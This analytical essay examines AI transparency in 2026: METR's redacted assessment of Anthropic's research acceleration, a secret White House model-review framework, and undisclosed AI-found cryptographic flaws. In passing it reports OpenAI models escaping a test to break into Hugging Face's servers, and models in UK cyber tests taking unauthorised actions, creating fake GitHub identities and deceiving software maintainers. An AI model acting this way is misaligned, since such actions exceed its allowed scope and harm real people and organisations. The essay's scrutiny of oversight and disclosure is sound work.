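Under the newest terms, Anthropic gave up its power to block METR's conclusions but kept control of the evidence. The terms protect critical conclusions from suppression, but they do much less to help readers judge whether those conclusions are right.

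### The November assessment

AI developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. If this makes progress much faster, people may have less time to test each new model and fix its faults. METR therefore set out to measure how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use.

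They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

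METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80% of it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers described early signs that this might soon change.

All of this is public. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, say whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing, and freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to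 remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR included a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material included key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress, which means getting more ability out of the same amount of computing power. Algorithmic progress is an obvious possible source of an acceleration that did not come from extra compute, so readers lacked some of the most useful evidence for judging the 80% figure.

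Details about bottlenecks matter for judging forecasts of AI progress. A bottleneck is anything that would keep research from speeding up further even if AI did more of the work, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) listed as one of METR's central conclusions that nobody had observed a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He regretted the redactions, but wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. The soundness of that extrapolation depends heavily on the bottlenecks, but outsiders could see only METR's conclusion about them, not the details.

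METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to put it together. This seriously limits attestation. An outside reviewer can easily confirm that a redacted passage contains what the company claims, but here METR had to weigh ambiguous evidence, and other experts might have weighed it differently. Readers received METR's best judgement without the means to form their own, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Cotra (2026) raises a similar concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

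Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR said that its table and its notes in the text covered every redaction important to its conclusions. This told readers where the gaps were, which they had not known for the evidence missing from the February risk report.

Secrecy could mislead the public, and so could press coverage. AP (2026) summed up the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It left out that the finding applied only to well-specified tasks, although METR had been free to publish that limit and the wide range around its estimate.

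### A speed-up of 1.97

METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote for the public with what it wrote for internal use. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) recounts the history of one sentence.

In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

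The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate of 1.97, but also with 1.3 or 1.5, and few readers would have guessed 1.97. They did not see the estimate or, more importantly, the company's admission that the true figure might already be above two.

Anthropic has a reasonable defence. It believed that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its best guess was below two. A figure such as 1.97 also looks far more precise than it is, because METR's own analysis of the benchmark scores could produce anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

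Another difference is that Anthropic's sentence describes how much AI sped up the company's research, while METR's headline estimate of "around twice the rate" covers acceleration from all causes. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.8 times what it was. On that simple calculation, METR's estimate does not contradict what Anthropic told the public in August.

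None of this explains why Anthropic left out its own uncertainty. It could have written "close to a factor of two, and possibly above it" without making the statement longer. That phrase seems unlikely to help a rival build a better model, since Anthropic had already said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster. The measurements behind the estimate might be valuable to competitors, but Anthropic could have published the conclusion without them.

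The wording mattered because Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on November 5, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and found that the risk report had understated the acceleration. Readers of the August report had to wait until November to learn that the company might have crossed the threshold, and a delay like that makes an early warning less useful.

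One encouraging part of this example is that METR had both versions and could tell the public how their tone differed. Anthropic gave up very little by allowing this. An outside reviewer can check whether a public summary is a fair account of the private one without publishing the evidence, and it would have been useful to publish such a check alongside the risk report in August.

### METR's independence

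The more the public has to rely on METR, the more METR's independence matters. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models. METR used them mostly for data analysis. This arrangement is usual for METR, which says on its home page that it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon to assess risk, and that these companies have provided access and tokens for its evaluations, research and engineering.

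When Anthropic announced the embedded team, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the arrangement raised questions about independent oversight and transparency. People who work beside a company's staff for months learn things that nobody could discover from outside, which makes METR's judgement better informed. But they may also come to share the staff's assumptions, which gives outsiders a reason to worry about that judgement.

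METR's own disclosures, which Bot Mutiny describes, give more specific reasons for doubt. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR investigated. The original plan included a check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check partway through. METR had not reached any conclusion, so Anthropic was not hiding a known result. Still, outsiders have no independent figures for judging whether the company puts enough of its resources into safety. Removing a topic from a review can withhold as much information as redacting the findings, and readers know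 about this case only because METR mentioned it.

METR's record suggests that it hasn't softened its reviews to please Anthropic. In May it called the company's evidence inadequate, in October it said the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked, and in November it found that the company had understated how fast its research was accelerating. The record can't show what METR might have written if it didn't need future access, but its criticisms became no milder as its access grew.

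### The request from Parliament

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of the British House of Commons, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's assessment. He also asked about the basis for the redactions.

On December 4, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the complete report or the omitted material. In a letter to Byrne, White (2026) wrote that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic called METR's findings serious and broadly agreed with its conclusions. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and described this as "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

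Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He acknowledged the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of print, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He wrote that the committee had to scrutinise developments in AI and needed evidence to judge the risks to the country. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11, and added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

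That accusation is only partly fair. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for companies to slow the pace of development, and White mentions in the letter Amodei's more recent proposal for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. If faster progress is dangerous, information that helps rivals speed up is dangerous too, whatever its commercial value to Anthropic. White gave both commercial sensitivity and the acceleration of other developers as reasons.

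But both reasons concern information reaching other developers. Neither explains why a committee could not read it in confidence, and Byrne addressed that omission directly in the second letter. Anthropic might fear that politicians would leak the material, or that other parliaments would then demand the same. It can also bind METR with a contract and end METR's access, but it has no such power over members of Parliament. These would be real objections, but White did not raise them.

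Even with a confidential copy, the committee's members would need expert help with evidence that METR's and Anthropic's researchers found hard to interpret. They could more easily check whether the redactions matched the stated reason, as METR had done for the pilot report in 2025. White's letter praised Anthropic's partnership with the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, but neither White nor Byrne suggested that its experts might read the missing evidence for the committee. As of December 5, Anthropic had six days left to answer.

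## The unpublished White House framework for testing AI models

Anthropic withheld evidence from the public but published its capability thresholds and conclusions. The US government has been more secretive about its reviews of AI models. By August 1, 2026, White House officials had finished a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. They went through it with a group of technology companies on August 4 but have refused to publish it.

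### What is known about the framework

President Trump called for the framework in a June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

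In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Developers could use it to ask whether a model was covered, and could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else. They would also help the government choose "trusted partners", who would get early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

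Most of what is known about the finished framework comes from unnamed people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies only to closed models, which people can use but not download, and only to those with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition, which leaves officials a lot of discretion. Officials from several parts of the administration would review each model, which would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

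The developer's employees would also have limited access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that many earlier proposals overlooked the risks of companies using unreleased models internally. If the reports are right, the framework addresses part of a real problem, and the government is passing up credit for that by not publishing it.

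The order mentions only cyber tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the government also reviews models for help with biological weapons.

### Secret tests and secret rules

There are good reasons to keep test questions and detailed results away from attackers and out of training data. But the rules cover matters such as which models the government reviews, who reviews them, what happens if the reviewers are worried, and who gets early access. Very little of that information would help anyone carry out a cyberattack.

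The government's own practice in biology supports this. The government published its dual-use research policies in full, including the July 2026 ban, because researchers have to follow them.

The case for hiding the exact threshold for a covered model is stronger, since a developer that knew it could tune a model to score just below it. But according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials may share the threshold with AI developers "as appropriate". Developers are best placed to game the threshold, so hiding it from everyone else gives little extra protection.

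The June order classified the tests but not the framework. When Axios asked about the framework on August 3, a White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but gave no reason for withholding it. Forlini (2026) wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it was unclear whether officials were worried about national security or simply didn't want outside researchers to comment.

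### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a non-partisan non-profit, asked four federal agencies for the framework's text, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It filed the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, subject to certain exemptions. The group also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for software flaws that companies find with AI.

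The group asked the agencies to hurry, partly because new models were already going through the review. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, and another White House office asked the group to deliver its request by other means. The memorandum says that none of the agencies had produced a record by September 1, and Protect Democracy sued.

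Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks how the government grants or withholds access to models, but does not seek classified information, including the benchmarks and thresholds. The group argues that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it hasn't seen, and that a company the government excludes can't find out why.

The complaint also gives a reason to doubt that the framework is as voluntary as its name suggests. On June 12, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with an export-control directive, which led to a worldwide suspension of access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on June 30. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model for review would probably remember that the government had other ways to stop a release. Allen (2026) adds in *Uncovering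 the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before, and that the public therefore should not have to trust it blindly.

Another of Protect Democracy's arguments is less convincing. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, and by late August both OpenAI and outside evaluators had published detailed accounts. Protect Democracy complained that nobody outside could tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of behaviour. The worry is fair, but the answer may be in the classified benchmarks, which the group had said it did not want. The framework's text may or may not name the broad kinds of behaviour that reviewers look for.

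### Thirty records withheld in full

In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. But on October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four agencies, refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. It provided an index describing each record and the legal grounds for withholding it. The table is based on the account in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

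| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

**Exemption 1** protects national security information that the government has properly classified. The office wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That appears to conflict with the official's answer in August, which treated the framework as unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or the official may have been wrong. Officials had also gone through the framework with staff from several companies, which would be odd for a classified document unless everyone present had security clearance.

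**Exemption 3** applies when another law forbids disclosure. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The Act might cover some of what companies told the government about their customers, but it is less obvious why it would cover rules that the government wrote itself.

**Exemption 4** covers confidential commercial information. The government says it drew the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This is one of its better arguments, because rivals would like to see those lists. The names might also help hackers looking for a way to reach an unreleased model. But neither reason would prevent the government from publishing how it chooses partners, or how many are banks, hospitals or foreign governments.

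Exemption 5 protects several kinds of internal communication, including legal advice, communications with the president, and discussions before a decision. It fits the draft executive order well but the framework less well, since officials had announced that the framework was complete. The government could argue that the July 31 text was still a draft, and Forlini's sources described the August 4 meeting as a review of the current draft.

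The act requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. In its original request, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the government to say how much of each document was exempt and where the exempt passages were. The office answered that it could not separate anything for release from any of the 60 pages. That is plausible for the customer names, but it is much harder to believe that seven pages of voluntary rules contain no sentence fit for release, when the executive order had already described the main features in public. Anthropic redacted its risk reports passage by passage, even though they cover far more sensitive matters.

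The index shows that officials began clearing trusted partners by June 25, more than a month before they finished the framework. The only record the government cites for its legal authority is a draft of an executive order. The index lists nothing described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had refused to release information on the framework despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on November 6.

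### Which companies have seen the rules

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft before the government finished it. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Anthropic and OpenAI at the August 4 meeting. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from these conversations, although Forlini's sources said various smaller companies also attended the meeting. Companies without an invitation had no other way to see the text.

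Large developers can therefore plan their releases around rules that some competitors have never read. Smaller developers also worry that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. Whether that worry is justified depends partly on how the government uses the framework, which smaller developers can't check either.

Because the framework leaves out open models, the companies that make them avoid a 30-day review but may miss out on the apparent approval that comes with it. Nolan notes that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that most worry Washington. The government may have had little choice, since developers can't take back a model that people have already downloaded, and Chinese companies have no obvious reason to submit theirs before release.

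Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and groups from both left and right signed it, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity. The signatories accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own AI rules, and that secrecy could entrench the largest companies.

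This is a modest request, and the government has not publicly explained why it could not meet it. Its legal grounds for withholding the document do not settle whether it should do so, because it can choose to publish much of what the act allows it to withhold.

### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

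The accord had no dates until December 3, when officials and the companies agreed on deadlines for "four central goals", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By December 31, each company must have an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and must hire an outside auditor to do the same. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing a deadline.

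None of these deadlines requires anyone to publish what the auditors find. A company could meet all four even if its auditor reported only to its board. Such a report might still make the company's models safer, because the board could order staff to fix any problems. But it would not be attestation, since the public would learn only that an audit had taken place.

Financial auditing shows how the companies could do better without revealing sensitive details. The auditor of a listed company publishes an opinion on the accounts and keeps the working papers private. AI auditors could publish a similar opinion on each company's safety controls and say whether the company stopped them from disclosing anything important. Anthropic had already agreed to terms much like these for METR's November assessment.

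### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute has published test results that embarrassed the companies involved. In summer 2026 it disclosed that two models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nolan reports that the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to deceive the people who maintain real software.

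The institute shared responsibility with the companies because it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their main cyber safeguards. Its researchers admitted that they did not fully understand why the models had moved on to real targets. They explained that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents.

This disclosure named the models, counted the actions and described the test conditions. An attacker would gain little from it, since fake accounts and deceptive emails are old tricks. Other testers learned that they needed tighter network controls. A government body can evidently publish a serious cyber result about a named model without revealing a method of attack, although one disclosure isn't enough to tell how much else the institute keeps private.

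The institute's weakness is that it depends on developers to provide their models. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

Whatever Anthropic's reasons, the institute has the same incentive as private testers to avoid publishing bad news. Ruberry reports fears in Britain that only the American government would review the most advanced models. Britain would then depend on those reviews without knowing the rules behind them or whether it would be given the results.

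## Cryptographic weaknesses found by AI in 2026

AI developers also test whether their models can break cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. While a high score on a biology test usually reflects dangerous knowledge that experts already had, a model that does well on a cryptography test may have found a new flaw. Its developer then has to decide what to do about the flaw as well as how to report the ability.

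Anthropic had to decide more than once in 2026 whether to publish cryptographic weaknesses found by AI. In July it published a complete attack on a signature scheme that nobody used yet. In December Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today, but would not say which kind.

### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a website or message is authentic. Its designers had submitted it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards. NIST wanted new schemes that would withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use.

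HAWK had survived two years of expert review before Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the strength of the scheme's keys, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, and the researcher who guided it was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For HAWK's smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, though larger versions remained impractical to break.

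Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, at least four weeks before it told the public, and they helped verify the result (The Hacker News, 2026). The company also consulted academics and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it used NIST's public mailing list to announce the attack and released a full paper with working code. The designers withdrew HAWK within a week. In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) took this as a sign that NIST's evaluation process worked.

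Publishing the code created almost no risk, because HAWK had no users to attack. It also let anyone check the claim. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack like this is extremely easy to verify, since other people can run it. Anthropic's other main result that day, on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, was much harder to check. Two of the company's researchers had every detail and still took nearly a month to become confident in the result.

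Green also thought the timing was good, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms and AI can test the new ones before everyone depends on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems that cryptography is based on.

Anthropic recognised that HAWK was an easy case. It asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world consequences, and suggested that academia, government and industry work out an answer together. From that summer, the labs and the Trump administration were privately discussing more serious findings, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

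### Why the usual procedure suited HAWK

Anthropic followed coordinated disclosure with HAWK, as is normal in software security. Under this practice, someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately. The maintainers get an agreed period, often about 90 days, to write a fix and send it to users, and then the finder publishes the details. The delay protects users, and the deadline gives the maintainers a reason to hurry. Publication lets other programmers check the fix and avoid the same mistake.

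Fixing a flaw before disclosing it works when a few people can make the fix quietly, as HAWK's designers could by withdrawing a proposal. But a widely used algorithm has no single maintainer, and if its mathematics has a weakness, browsers, banks, phones and payment systems all have to switch to another. Nobody can ask millions of organisations to do that in secret, so the weakness has to be made public before it is fixed.

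Even completely replacing a weak algorithm would leave some of the damage. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a notice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government networks and breaks foreign codes. In it, the agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A new algorithm protects future messages but not already stored copies of old ones. Delaying publication reduces the harm from those copies only because many secrets matter less as they age.

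Cryptographers already have replacements in NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. When the vulnerable thing can't be replaced, as with the human body's weakness to a new virus, whoever finds the weakness might wait indefinitely for a safe time to publish.

### A week of warnings

The public learned about the more serious weaknesses bit by bit. The table draws mainly on *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

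| Date | Source | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic | AI had found a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards; outside cryptographers judged it impractical |
| December 2 | NSA | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use; the most sensitive US networks should "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum standards |
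| December 2 | NSA and two other US cyber offices | The discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies | They supported a faster switch |
| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | The discovery was new and valid, and separate from the work Anthropic had published on November 30 |
| December 3 | NIST | It still trusted its post-quantum standards and would soon set earlier dates for retiring the old ones |
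| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models |

In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". VandeHei reports that the companies, and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. In the joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said only that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. Both accounts can be true, but the one the government received is more worrying.

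Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed that it concerned algorithms in current use but would not name them or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Whitehouse referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

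The two companies told the public that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed and do not affect the post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The companies disclosed even less than the NSABB had wanted to publish about H5N1 in 2011, since the board would at least have named the virus.

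The companies also withheld their "exact discovery timelines". Anthropic had said in July how long the HAWK attack took and what it cost. Similar figures for a serious weakness could help a hostile state estimate how hard it would be to find, which is a plausible reason for secrecy. But the dates would also show how long the companies and the government waited before warning anyone, and naming the month of each discovery seems unlikely to help an attacker much.

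In deciding which flaws to publish and which to withhold, Anthropic seems to have cared more about whether an attack might soon become practical than about whether people used the algorithm. The attack it published on November 30 concerned standards that are already spreading, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Anthropic could publish that attack because nobody could carry it out.

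### The reported request for a pause

On December 3 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted them to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. The newspaper cited unnamed people, and neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request when Faisal wrote. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but says it is unclear whether every company agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

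A pause goes much further than withholding results. If nobody does the research, there is nothing to leak, but defenders learn nothing either.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, argued for careful disclosure without slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that researchers strengthen cryptography by attacking it, and that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she doesn't think the findings show that current encryption is failing, but she wants organisations to prepare faster and build defences they can adapt. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the article in their statement, which didn't mention a pause.

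Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, which supports Goldwasser's view that others will find them too. The support would be stronger if the companies had said they found the same weaknesses.

The fear of theft is harder to answer. A state that would need years to develop an attack might steal a finished one much sooner. And once defenders know they must replace an algorithm, they learn little from developing a working attack except how quickly to replace it.

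But the same kind of research also tests candidate replacements, of which HAWK was one, and a pause on all cryptography research would stop those tests just as organisations hurry to adopt new algorithms. Asking the labs only to stop developing known weaknesses into working attacks would reduce the danger of theft with much less harm to research. VandeHei describes the request as a pause on "this front", which suggests a narrower pause like this, while Faisal describes a broader halt.

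### The cost of a warning without details

The NSA warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems" in its own notice, but the joint notice it signed the same day played down the danger. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). The notices don't strictly contradict each other, because a threat can be serious without being close. But by Saturday a US official was assuring people that they didn't need to hoard food, and Caputo and colleagues found that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the severity.

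Experts disagreed about the kind of threat. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Ben-Sasson (2026) read the NSA's warning as support for his long-standing call to prepare for quantum computers. But Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, concluded that the discovery was probably an attack that works on ordinary computers.

People tried to work out the algorithm's name despite the secrecy. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance listed encryption methods for operators to remove, including some that websites commonly use. Valsorda inferred from the guidance that the flaw affects a common form of elliptic-curve cryptography. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him much the same, but warned that cryptographers don't use the word "broken" as most people do. Matthew Prince, whose internet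 company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the flaw also affects RSA, another widely used method, but Valsorda thought RSA might be fine for a while.

The joint statement doesn't settle the question. If Valsorda's inference is right, withholding the name protected very little, because capable attackers can read the guidance too. If he is mistaken, some organisations may replace the wrong systems first. The government could hardly avoid this problem, since any instructions precise enough to help defenders also give attackers clues.

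Bitcoin relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. The companies didn't say whether the weaknesses affect it, so investors also had to guess. Cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. Bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 around the time of the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. A flaw in bitcoin's signatures would be a good reason to sell, but most investors couldn't know whether there was one, which gave an unfair advantage to anyone who did know and chose to trade.

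Soghoian worries more about a rushed replacement of encryption. He compares it to the worldwide repair of computer dates before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing, and warns that hasty changes can take important systems down. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the notices and that the switch was a strategic priority, not an emergency. Organisations without a briefing can't tell whose example to follow, because those with inside knowledge have set very different timetables. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The NCSC left its timetable unchanged, with a deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems.

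Independent cryptographers would normally judge the claim, but they had nothing to examine. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised to keep them secret and would lose access to further information if they spoke. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that they have broken a system, without revealing how, by solving a public challenge. But that would reveal which algorithm is weak, and it requires a working attack, which the companies do not have, according to VandeHei.

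The best outside evidence for the discovery is Whitehouse's statement that it is valid. This is a form of attestation from an agency, the NCSC, that has no product to sell. But the NCSC learned of the discovery from the Americans, and Whitehouse didn't tell reporters whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves. The companies' haste to replace their encryption is also some evidence. They benefit from a reputation for powerful models, but replacing encryption years early is expensive, so publicity is probably not their only motive.

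The NSA's role in deciding what to disclose is also a problem, because an agency that breaks codes may want to keep a useful flaw secret. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about these weaknesses and was exploiting them, though he admits that only people with access to classified information can say. The government has a process for deciding when to reveal security flaws it finds, but he thinks this process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover flaws in mathematics. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, which would be surprising if it wanted to keep the flaw for itself.

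The joint statement sets no date for publishing the details, although coordinated disclosure normally includes one. If Anthropic and OpenAI wait until other organisations have replaced the weak algorithms, outside cryptographers may not see the evidence until after 2030, unless someone else finds and publishes the same weaknesses first.

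## Laws that require publication and permit redaction

In the spring of 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Both companies had promised the Biden White House to publish reports on all significant new public models, according to *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. Some people argued that Google had kept its promise, because the commitment didn't require a report to come out with the model. But for several weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety tests.

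Later that year California lawmakers decided that voluntary publication was not enough. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, says that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks, which set out their capability thresholds and safeguards, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, uses almost the same words.

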